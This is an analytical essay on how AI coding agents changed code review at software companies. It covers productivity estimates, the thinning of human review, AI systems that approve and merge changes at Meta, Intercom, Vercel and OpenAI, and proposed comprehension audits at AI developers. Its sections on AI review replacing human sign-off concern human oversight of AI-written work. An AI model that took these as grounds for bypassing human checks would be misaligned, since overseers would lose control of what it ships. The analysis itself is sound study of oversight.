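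Comparing output before and after June 2025 would credit AI with everything else that changed that summer. But developers started using AI in different months, so He and colleagues could compare each one with colleagues in the same month. Their preferred model is

log(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + γₜ + β·Aᵢₜ + εᵢₜ.

*y* is the number of pull requests that developer *i* wrote in month *t*, and α is that developer's usual level. γ covers anything that affected everyone that month, such as the target, a holiday or a new AI model. *A* changes from 0 to 1 when the developer starts using AI, and ε is random variation. β measures how much more the developer's output rose after starting to use AI than their colleagues' output did.

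β is the effect of AI only if the developers who took it up would otherwise have followed the same trend as everyone else. Their output was flat in the months before they started, which supports this. It can't rule out that some developers took up AI and resolved to work differently in the same month.

In this model β is 0.20, which means about 22% more pull requests. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet started, give 14% and 18%, and neither result is clearly different from zero. The model also treats the gain as a single step, so it understates a gain that grows with use. He and colleagues account for accumulated use and estimate that by April 2026 developers were producing about 1.46 times as many pull requests as they would have without AI. That estimate should be treated with more caution, because productive developers also accumulate more use.

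Output per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and the data can't show how much of it came from AI.

The company probably produced a lot more code. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the engineers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Nobody measured how useful the code was.

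The same method doesn't work for review. Everybody got AI reviewers at about the same time, and after June 2025 these reviewed 82% of pull requests, whether or not the author used AI that month. That leaves no group of developers without AI review to compare with, so the review figures show what happened at the company but don't isolate the cause.

### What happened to review

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Human review coverage, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed, fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI review coverage rose from about 19% to 84%.

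Shares can mislead when the total triples. For every 100 earlier pull requests there are now about 310, which gives these counts:

| Review received | Earlier share | Later share | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written human comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |
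| AI review (overlaps with the rows above) | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

These counts are approximate because the baselines differ. The 3.1 figure compares April 2026 with the first four months of 2025 for the whole company, while the shares come from a monthly series for the smaller sample. The share of merged pull requests with a human comment peaked at about 48% before the target. Starting from that peak, the first row would rise from 48 to 65. He and colleagues also put silent approvals at roughly 50% throughout, but the table uses 47% so that the shares add up.

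The engineers commented on more pull requests than before and looked at more than twice as many. But the number of pull requests with no written human comment quadrupled, from about 61 to 245. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Three a month may have been all that people had time for.

Waiting times suggest the same thing. The 90th-percentile time to finish a merged pull request rose to about 66 hours in 2025, as volume grew, and fell again in early 2026. For pull requests with a written human comment, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak of about 114, and was still about 73 in 2026. The overall wait fell because fewer changes went through this careful review. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review.

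By the end, AI contributed to about 90% of pull requests. He and colleagues compared these with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. The data therefore don't support the idea that people were approving AI-written code with less scrutiny. Human review became thinner for all code, although *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that in public AI repositories it tends to decline as signs of automation increase.

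### A lower bar that nobody announced

Everyone involved could review each change less thoroughly while still believing in thorough review, and the company never had to decide that lower standards were acceptable. Its target counted merged changes, so a change stuck in review added nothing. No metric tracked how thorough a review was, so an approval without comments added as much as one that followed an hour of careful reading. Time spent reviewing a colleague's code also left engineers less time to write their own.

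He et al. cite Goodhart's law here, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model fits better because the pull request count remained a fairly good measure, and any damage was to code review.

The target may not have been the main cause, though. Output barely changed when it was announced, and a large volume of easily produced code would strain reviewers even at a company with no target. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of pressure at another large software company, from interviews with 24 developers and a survey of 2,590. Of those who could compare their experience with the time before AI, 42% said they more often felt pressure to review faster, and 13% said they felt it less often. Forty-seven percent said they more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, and 19% said they did so less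 often.

One interviewee mentioned a need to merge three pull requests a week and said that such numbers may count for more in performance reviews. Another said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review." The researchers chose most interviewees for their heavy review loads, and only 9% of the people they emailed answered the survey, so the results may overstate the strain. But developers can be under strain even while the number of pull requests rises. *EngThrive* (2026) notes that at Microsoft, pull requests per developer rose by more than 20% in the first two months of compulsory remote work in 2020, while 78% of developers reported feeling burned out.

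In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI review had slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, probably because the people who turn to it are already overloaded.

An approval without comments may or may not mean that the reviewer read the code. Some developers just approve a change when the AI review has no real comments, according to anecdotes in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, an industry newsletter. Those changes are checked only for what the AI looks for, even though a person has signed off on them. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, more than half of the developers said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time.

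There is a more favorable reading. In the same survey, 71% said their own reviews had moved toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviewing. Reviewers who no longer have to point out small mistakes surely do sometimes think hard about the design, find nothing wrong and approve without comment. But a reviewer who found a design problem would normally have to write it down, and at the company He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer commented on no more pull requests than before.

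### Setting the bar openly

Some companies have decided explicitly which changes can skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts most eligible changes through several filters. It first excludes certain kinds of code, such as code covered by financial reporting law. A statistical model then ranks the change by how likely it is to cause a production incident (a failure in a running service). Finally, an AI reviewer reads the change and can accept it only if it finds no sign of risk and rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. A change that fails any filter goes to a person.

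Meta then deliberately relaxed the threshold, from letting through only the safest 25% of changes by risk score to letting through the safest 50%. The system has now reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. But those rates cover the whole rollout, so they don't isolate the effect of relaxing the threshold. The system also selects safer changes, which would have caused fewer problems under human review too.

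Meta's divisions can set their own risk thresholds. One set its threshold for bot-written changes so loosely that the risk score has effectively no role there, and the division relies on the AI reviewer instead. Much of the authority that individual reviewers once had now belongs to whoever chooses these settings. An advantage is that people can find a setting, see who changed it and argue about it, which they can't do with a thousand hurried approvals.

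Intercom, which makes customer service software, measured progress toward a doubling target by dividing merged pull requests by everyone in research and development, including designers and managers. In Fin's *2×*, its technology chief concedes that the measure is imperfect and advises other companies not to let that hold them back. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes an AI reviewer in which separate agents check different things, such as whether the change matches its description and whether the logic is correct. The reviewer approved 19.2% of merged pull requests with no human involved, and 86% of those were 20 lines or shorter.

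Intercom argues that the realistic alternative to AI review was tired people clicking "approve", and figures from a company studied by He and colleagues make that believable. Intercom brought in its auditors before expanding the system, and any engineer can still ask for a human review.

But Intercom also set a goal of having AI approve more than half of all pull requests by the end of April 2026. To raise the share from 19%, Intercom has to let the AI approve riskier changes, or engineers have to write more changes that qualify. The AI reviewer doesn't accept large pull requests, so engineers have a reason to split them. As Intercom says, small changes are easier to check and undo, but splitting also raises the number of merged pull requests, which the company's main target measures.

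These policies can shift quickly. Until recently, the web company Vercel required human approval for every change to one of its codebases. According to Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, an AI agent now reviews and merges most changes there alone.

### Reverts as a measure of quality

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. At April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts per developer had risen 1.4 times while all pull requests had risen 1.8 times. If thinner review had let through a wave of broken code, the share of reverts should have risen.

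The researchers also looked for follow-up fixes. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository in the week after merging an AI-written change than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which faulty code would not explain. They were more active in general, and the increase in bug fixes was not noticeably larger than the increase in new features.

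This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and there is some support from elsewhere. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted 1.1% of code changes written with Claude Code and 1.6% of those written by people. Changes from another tool, OpenHands, fared worse than human ones. Intercom reports that engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code and 5.39% of human-written ones.

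The tenfold gap at Intercom may be misleading. Honeycomb, a software company that set itself a similar goal, points out in *30 to 70 PRs a Day* that if AI approves more of the easy changes, people are left with the hard ones. The human revert rate then rises even if nobody's work gets worse.

The measure that He and colleagues use has a different weakness. It counts pull requests that revert earlier changes, not pull requests that were later reverted. They found that AI-written pull requests were much less likely to be reverts, but a programmer can undo a change with a single command and has little need for AI to do it. The result therefore provides almost no evidence about whether AI-written code is more reliable.

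Programmers usually repair a faulty change with a new one instead of reverting it. *ReDef* (2025) counted about 3.37 million fixes in 22 software projects, and only 13% of them were reverts. At the company He and colleagues studied, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times at April 2026 levels of AI use, faster than pull requests overall. Engineers may have been repairing new faults or finally getting to old ones, but nobody can tell which without records from the company's bug tracker. Fin reports that Intercom used its extra capacity to cut a backlog of product defects by 54%.

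#### Incidents

An incident can hurt customers without producing a revert, since engineers may restart a server or switch off a feature instead. More changes also mean more failures, even if the failure rate per change stays the same. Honeycomb had about 18.5 incidents a quarter in 2024, then 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second, while its engineers merged roughly 2.5 times as many pull requests as before. It had no automatic approval, so that can't have caused the increase. It also reports no spectacular failure caused by AI.

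Other evidence conflicts. Fin says that downtime from faulty code changes at Intercom fell by 35% while deployments doubled. But *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros, a company that sells engineering analytics, showing that incidents per pull request grew several times faster than output.

#### Security faults

Like DORA's count of failed changes, a revert rate leaves out undiscovered security holes. Reviewers sometimes miss even the holes that a tool can detect. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examined AI-written changes meant to tidy up existing code. Some of them introduced problems that a security scanner flags, and developers merged them with no visible discussion of security.

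#### Loss of understanding

Engineers also read one another's code to learn how the system works. If they stop, nobody knows why the code is the way it is when something later breaks. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken mail viewing for almost everyone. The team realized this only after merging the fix.

In their survey, 49% of developers said that authors were more often unable to explain their own changes than before AI, and 26% said less often. Sixty-two percent agreed that review now felt less like a chance to mentor colleagues. Review had also become less useful for keeping up with the codebase according to 43%, while 38% disagreed. One interviewee had built an AI review agent but hesitated to let it run daily on its own, because reading pull requests was their main way of finding out what was happening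 in the product.

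## Human code review at AI developers and at Amazon

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Losing track of how the code works may be more dangerous at AI developers than elsewhere, because a fault in the code that trains a model can end up in the model itself, where it may be undetectable and removing it takes a new training run. No leading AI developer has published figures on how well its staff understand AI-written code, so the evidence comes from public projects, company announcements and remarks by individual employees.

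### Review in public AI projects

The study examines public code on GitHub from 224 organizations, 179 of which are AI developers. The other 45 are larger organizations, such as Google and Microsoft, and the researchers counted only their AI projects. They compared pull requests from October 2025 to June 2026 with those from the first quarter of 2024, before programmers made much use of coding agents (AI systems that carry out whole programming tasks).

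The researchers identified AI-written changes by looking for signatures that coding tools leave in a project's history, accounts belonging to coding agents, and the names that some tools automatically give to their working copy of the code. In the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests had at least one of these traces. The true share must be higher, because some tools leave no trace and one common way of merging erases the traces left by others. The group without detected AI use therefore contains an unknown amount of AI-written code, which probably makes the groups look more alike than they are.

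| Merged pull requests | Reviewed by another person, early 2024 | Reviewed by another person, June 2026 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI detected | none found | 71% | none found | 1.4 |
| Accounts submitting in bulk | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of the changes without detected AI use. They reviewed AI-written changes less often, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappears when the researchers weight each project by its number of regular contributors instead of its number of pull requests. With that weighting, both rates were about 78% in June 2026. A few busy projects that review little of their AI-written code seem to explain the gap, and most teams appear to review AI-written code about as often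 as other code.

The bulk accounts are 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. The researchers defined this group by volume alone and don't claim that AI wrote its changes. The review rate for these changes has been below 30% since February 2026. In projects that were active throughout the study, the rate fell less, to a median of 40%, so part of the decline comes from newer projects entering the data. In the second quarter of 2026, the bulk accounts produced 15% of all merged pull requests, up from 5% in early 2024, and about 38% of those that no other person reviewed.

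Human comments per line fell by more than half, even where the researchers detected no AI. Much of the drop is because pull requests got longer. In that group, the average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while human comments on it fell from about 1.5 to 1.1. The line counts include automatically generated files, which nobody reads closely, and AI reviewers may now point out small mistakes before a person does. Even so, people are writing fewer comments although each pull request contains more to review.

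Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found a more encouraging trend in another set of public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. But for 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked the agent for it. Whether agents' code is reviewed more or less often than human-written code depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer. The developer knows what the change is for, but also wants it merged.

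### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Some employees of AI developers say openly that they have stopped reading code. The comprehension-audit paper quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying he "barely" looks at raw code anymore. A pseudonymous colleague wrote that people were still reading it as recently as one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realize they have no idea what they have been doing. These striking remarks come from a few people and don't show what is typical.

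OpenAI has also published an account of a project in which human review is optional. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team that built a software product without writing any code by hand. An engineer describes a task to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex writes the change, reviews it, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until they all approve it. Codex often merges the change as well. When a test fails unpredictably, the team often runs it again later instead of holding up the change. Automated checks still strictly enforce some rules, including limits on file size and on which parts of the program may depend on which others.

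The team grew from three engineers to seven. In five months it merged about 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day, and accumulated about a million lines of code. That is nearly 700 lines per pull request, so an engineer who reviewed as much as they submitted would have had to read more than 2,000 lines a day.

Anthropic added AI code review before human review, but only people can approve a change. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Several AI agents now look for bugs in nearly every pull request, check one another's findings, and rank them by severity. The share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%.

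With this increase, more changes now get detailed criticism, but the figures don't separate human comments from AI comments. The AI could account for the whole increase, and people could even be commenting less than before. Anthropic also reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Google's stricter measure would also count findings that engineers ignored, and Anthropic doesn't say how many there were. The figures come from Anthropic's announcement of a product it sells.

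An automated review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, which is much more than a scanner costs but far less than an hour of an engineer's time. In one case the tool flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken authentication, the part of a service that checks who a user is. The engineer said they wouldn't have caught it.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Anthropic's engineers have kept formal authority over merging. How much real authority they have depends on whether they investigate anything the AI didn't flag. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, wrote in July 2026 that the company was at a stage of AI adoption he defined as one where people step in only by exception. This suggests many approvals involve little independent reading. Engineers on the OpenAI project gave up even the formal requirement to approve, but they still write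 the rules the agents must follow.

### When corrections are cheap

Lopopolo defends the lack of blocking checks by arguing that when agents produce far more than people can examine, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." Requiring a human review before a merge is worthwhile when

p·c·(L − E) > R + W.

Here *p* is the chance that a change contains a fault, and *c* is the share of faults the reviewer catches. *L* is the full cost of a fault found after the merge, and *E* is the cost of fixing it before the merge. *R* is the cost of the reviewer's time, and *W* is the cost of the delay. Suppose 5% of changes contain a fault, the reviewer catches 60% of those faults, and the review and delay together cost $300. The review pays for itself only if finding a fault late costs at least $10,000 more than finding it early.

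Coding agents increase *W* because more work waits for each reviewer. They also reduce the part of *L* that comes from writing a repair, but they do much less to reduce the rest, which includes harm to users before anyone notices the fault and damage that a repair can't undo.

Lopopolo says the approach would be irresponsible for a team that produces little code. But a high rate of output isn't enough to make it responsible. The product was an internal test version with hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some outside testers, so a bad change could do only limited harm. If a team merged changes just as quickly into a hospital's record system, waiting would hold up just as much work, but errors would be much more harmful.

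On the OpenAI project, Codex copied weak patterns from the existing code, and at first the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They later gave most of this work to agents that look for such problems in the background. Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how well the structure of an entirely agent-written program will hold up over several years.

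The argument works best for faults that are obvious and reversible, such as a misplaced button or a page that won't load. Reverting a change doesn't restore deleted data or recover leaked data. If the authentication bug at Anthropic had locked users out, engineers would probably have known within minutes and reverted the change, but if it had let strangers in, a revert would not have recovered anything they took. The change was one line long, so a policy of skipping human review for small changes would have left the AI reviewer as the only safeguard.

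Some faults also stay hidden for a long time. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, recounts Microsoft's explanation of a November 2026 outage that took down its Outlook email service for most of a day. In July, Microsoft had installed a fix on the servers through which users reach its online office software. The fix contained a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain kind of load, and it remained in use worldwide for more than three months. Microsoft could not correct the bug until it knew about it, however quickly it could have written the correction.

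Microsoft says AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, and Woodruff believes people reviewed and tested the software in the traditional way. If so, the outage is also evidence against relying on human review. When reviewers are unlikely to catch a kind of fault, *c* is close to zero, and making every change wait for them mostly adds delay. Releasing a change to a small group of users first, or testing it under heavy load, may help more.

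### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon reportedly responded to a series of outages by requiring more human approval, but the company denies it. In early March 2026, customers of its shopping site couldn't check out or see prices. Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* reports that the disruption lasted six hours. Rogelberg (2026), in Fortune's *‘Proceed with caution’*, summarizes the Financial Times's reporting on internal emails and briefings. A briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning widespread damage, and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

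Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements false. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer followed inaccurate advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that it has since updated its internal guidance.

Fortune (2026) adds that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting where staff discussed the outages. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting. The deletion may have corrected an error or removed an embarrassing finding. Treadwell's email may also have described a plan that Amazon never carried out. The leaked documents are good evidence that managers considered a sign-off rule, but they don't establish that engineers ever had to follow one.

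Such a rule would add a gate owned by senior engineers. A reasonable argument for it is that AI lets junior engineers change systems they don't understand, and senior engineers are more likely to know what else depends on those systems. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues said that subtly wrong changes were a particular problem when the author was junior or came from another team.

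But whether AI helped with a change says little about how risky the change is. Where AI contributes to nearly all changes, as at the company with the doubling target, the rule would send almost all of junior engineers' work to senior staff, who might be too overloaded to review it before signing off. Engineers could also avoid the gate by not mentioning that they had used AI. And if Amazon's account is right, a rule about AI-written code would not have covered the one incident that involved AI, in which a person acted on bad advice from an AI tool.

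Agarwal and colleagues propose that requiring human approval only for high-risk changes can shorten the average wait, while requiring it for every change lengthens the wait. If Amazon was mainly concerned about widespread failures, it could have required senior approval for changes to widely used systems, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

Amazon has since revised its guideline on the role of software engineers. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, announced in October that the new version puts outcomes ahead of the choice of tools. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, reports that the guideline emphasizes results for customers over how much AI engineers use. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that this is an improvement, because rewarding the use of AI would draw effort away from checking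 its work. But an engineer's contribution to customers' results is harder to measure than AI use.

### What reviewers think would help

Reviewers did not always choose the shift toward design and intent that Newman and colleagues found. Fifty-six percent of developers said they now spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem, and 44% said that code authors discuss designs with them less beforehand. A reviewer may therefore be the first person other than the author to consider whether the change is a good idea, after the code is already written. Fifty-six percent also found reviewing more mentally draining than before. One interviewee felt like a mere go-between whose comments authors passed straight to their AI tools.

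The researchers asked which remedies developers had used or seen, and which two of those had helped most.

| Remedy | Used it or saw it used | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own changes before submitting them | 41% | 27% |
| Authors give more context on their intent | 36% | 26% |
| Teams write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
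| A check blocks changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
| Reviewers get training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |
| Meetings or messages promote a better review culture | 22% | 3% |

The most popular remedies move work from the reviewer back to the author. This makes sense when AI has saved authors much more time than it has saved reviewers. The last column favors common remedies because respondents could choose only from those they had encountered. Training does much better among people who had encountered it, about five in six of whom put it in their top two. Appeals to review culture do badly on both measures. All of these figures show what developers found helpful, and nobody has tested whether the remedies help reviewers catch more faults.

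Many teams also have authors run an AI review before they ask for a human one. Sixty-nine percent of respondents to the survey's questions on AI review had used or seen this, and they ranked it the most helpful AI-related strategy. It saves reviewers from pointing out routine mistakes, but they have to trust that the author ran the tool and dealt with its findings. One engineering manager reruns the AI review on submitted changes to check whether authors did this.

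Developers offered no remedy for relying too much on AI. Forty-six percent of those asked said that after relying on AI, they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient. Agarwal and colleagues describe how the problem could get worse over time. They used AI to help analyze 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads and built a theory of how the parts of code review affect one another. In their theory, people learn to review by reading code closely, so shallow reviews produce weaker reviewers, who know the codebase less well and review the next change even less thoroughly.

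The theory also suggests that reviewers read more carefully when a team holds people responsible for AI-written code. But it is a collection of hypotheses, and its sources include software vendors, enthusiastic early users, and posts that AI may have written. It can explain why a team's reviews might get worse, but not how often this happens.

### Auditing whether people understand the code

The comprehension-audit paper proposes a new gate to prevent this loss of understanding at AI developers. Independent auditors would select a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. The work might consist of hundreds of pull requests. The auditors would study it without telling the people responsible, then call them to a meeting at short notice.

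The meeting would resemble the oral defense of a thesis and might last up to 90 minutes. The staff would have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail, without using AI to find answers. Every important question would need a good answer from at least one of them. They wouldn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, which nobody in the field can fully do. If they failed, the company would have to stop releasing anything that depends on the work, even for internal use, until they showed that they understood it. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's right to release.

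The paper gives a fictional example of a problem that an audit could find but ordinary review records would miss. A team has built a system that tests different versions of a model and automatically passes on the best one. The system's tests pass, and a colleague has reviewed every pull request. The team's leader tells the auditors that the system ignores any test run that stops early. In fact, it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could be chosen as the best. Nobody present knows whether that has ever happened, and the team fails the audit.

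Auditors would examine only a sample. If a fraction *f* of a company's work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. When only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Random audits can therefore reveal a widespread loss of understanding with fairly few checks, but they are poor at finding one neglected component. The researchers would also let auditors choose work with warning signs, such as a sharp rise in output along with fewer review comments.

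The proposed trial of 22 audits would take two auditors about three months. It would use about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the auditors' initial training and the work of giving them access. That is roughly 52 hours per audit, compared with 20 minutes for one of Anthropic's AI reviews. Auditors could use AI to prepare, but the meeting would still take a lot of people's time because its purpose is to test people.

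The audit is also deliberately narrow. In another fictional example, an engineer discards a strange test result, can't justify the decision, and forgets to record the problem in the bug tracker. The team still passes, with recommendations, because the engineer understands what happened and what remains unexplained. The researchers want people to admit mistakes without fear of failing, but a company could therefore pass every audit and still release work based on bad judgment.

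No company has tried the audits, and product teams would have strong reasons to resist a gate that could halt a release after one bad meeting. Auditors who depend on the company for fees or access might hesitate to fail anyone, so the researchers would prefer a law that requires the audits and bars the company from choosing its auditor. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither has agreed to let them test what its staff understand.

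## Meta's product risk review

Comprehension audits are only a proposal, but Meta's product risk review is a safety gate already in use. Since 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has required Meta to review every new or changed product for privacy risks before launch, and an outside party inspects the process. In 2025 Meta began to automate most of these reviews. Outsiders know about the new process mainly from internal documents that reporters obtained, while the arguments for it come mainly from Meta's own publications.

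### The review that the FTC required

In 2012 the FTC accused Facebook (Meta's name until 2021) of telling users they could limit who saw their information while still sharing it with outside app developers. Facebook settled and agreed to run a privacy program. In 2019 the US government accused it of breaking that agreement, and Facebook accepted a $5 billion penalty and stricter rules.

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) contains those rules. Before introducing any new or modified product, service or practice, the company must assess the risks to users' data, the safeguards against them, and whether users have had enough notice. It must then record its decision, such as approval, conditional approval or rejection. For riskier projects, such as those aimed at minors or using health data, it must also write a report listing any safeguards it knew about but left out,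 and why. Each quarter the chief executive and an independent assessor receive these reports and a list of all the decisions.

The FTC's privacy review rules don't require a human reviewer. The FTC could have required one, since its rules on outside app developers mention "ongoing manual reviews and automated scans". It also told the company to take account of more efficient technology when updating its privacy program.

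Meta nevertheless relied mainly on people to run the gate. Its *Privacy Progress Update* covering 2024 describes a team of privacy experts from several departments who evaluated each project and determined what had to change before launch. If reviewers and the product team disagreed, the dispute went to senior managers and ultimately to the chief executive. According to Meta's job advertisement *Privacy Program Manager, AI Product*, the manager learned about a product from its developers, consulted legal, policy, security and other staff, and tried to find a solution they could all accept.

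Reviewers also considered whether a feature could harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. Updates could not go out to billions of users until risk assessors approved them, according to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR (Allyn and Bond, 2025).

Meta's privacy reviews took a lot of work. *Investing in Privacy* (2024) reported an average of 1,200 reviews a month. A year later the average was 1,400, or more than 60 every working day. Over 3,000 people at the company worked mainly on privacy, though many of them did not do reviews.

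Human review also had serious weaknesses. According to Meta's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021), the first outside assessment called for making the privacy organization more effective as an independent body and using more technology. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* (2023) quotes the assessor as saying the program still needed "substantial additional work". The FTC redacted the findings on privacy review in the public version, so outsiders can't tell what the human reviewers missed or how often.

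### Product teams get the final say

Meta reduced its privacy teams' power before the automated process became widely known. In early 2025, Huang's *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams' Sway Over Product Releases*, published by the technology news site The Information, reported that executives thought privacy reviews slowed launches. Privacy teams would have less authority to delay a product, and product teams would have the final say over which privacy risks were acceptable.

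Cheaper review can't fully explain the change in authority, because executives wanted faster launches and could have given product teams the final say without any new tool. But Meta had already begun automating reviews by then, and in 2024 it was reusing past decisions to speed up reviews of similar projects. Automation also made the change easier to defend, because Meta could let product teams decide and still record a review of every launch, as the FTC requires.

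### From questionnaire to launch

Under the new process, according to the documents that Allyn and Bond obtained, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases the team receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies areas of risk and lists requirements that the team must verify it has met before launching. People review a project only in some cases, for example if it involves new risks or the team wants more feedback.

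According to the documents, Meta planned to soon automate up to 90% of all risk assessments. Automating 90% of the 1,400 monthly privacy reviews would leave about 140 for people. Meta hasn't said how close it has come to 90%. In an internal post in March 2025, Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, described the change as "empowering product teams".

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for new and complex issues. The documents show that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Both could be true, since a small change to a teenager's account settings might be low-risk. The amount of human review in these areas would then depend largely on who decides what counts as low-risk.

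A few days later Meta went further and denied using AI to make any decisions about risk (Figueiredo, 2025, *Meta denies using AI in risk decisions after UK groups raise concern*). This is hard to reconcile with the slide on instant decisions, unless Meta meant that people write the rules and the software only works out which ones apply.

Meta's later publications give that reading some support. The next edition of Meta's *Privacy progress update*, covering 2025, describes a library of hundreds of reusable requirements. One requires Meta to delete a user's data within a certain time if the user asks. When a new product raises a question that the library doesn't cover, senior experts decide, and their decision becomes a requirement for later projects.

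Software also checks some of the results. *Privacy Review for Non-Maniacs* (Cohn-Gordon and Fonarov, 2026), a conference talk by Meta engineers, reports that about half of the company's roughly 500 requirements now rely on automated verifiers. Meta (2025) describes an internal system that turns requirements into tasks for product teams. The system closes a task once the team has fixed the underlying problem, and reopens it if someone closes it too soon. For requirements with automated verifiers, a team therefore can't complete a task just by marking it done. For the other 250 or so, Meta presumably still relies on the team's word, documents, or a human check.

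### Who decides that a project needs a human

| | Before 2025 | Process described in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual reviewer | Privacy and risk staff | Automated system |
| Who calls for a human review | Nobody had to, because it was the default | Usually the product team |
| Who confirms that the project meets the requirements | A technical review built into Meta's engineering tools | The product team, with automated checks for some requirements |
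| Who settles a disagreement about risk | Senior managers, and ultimately the chief executive | The product team has the final say, according to Huang |

The second row may matter most. In the worked example, a team that has the automated tool gains from human review only if it bears more than about 11% of any loss. Meta's product teams probably bear much less than that when a feature harms a user. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that their employer doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. Allyn and Bond report that Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch.

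Meta says in both editions of its progress update that privacy is a core component of engineers' performance evaluations. That should help, though launches are still easier to measure than privacy work.

Even a conscientious team has no reason to request a human review for a problem it hasn't noticed. The old process brought in people who might notice the problem, whether or not the developers were worried. Under the new process, the privacy team keeps whatever formal authority it has over requirements, but real authority over a project often depends on what the product team writes in the form.

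### The job cuts

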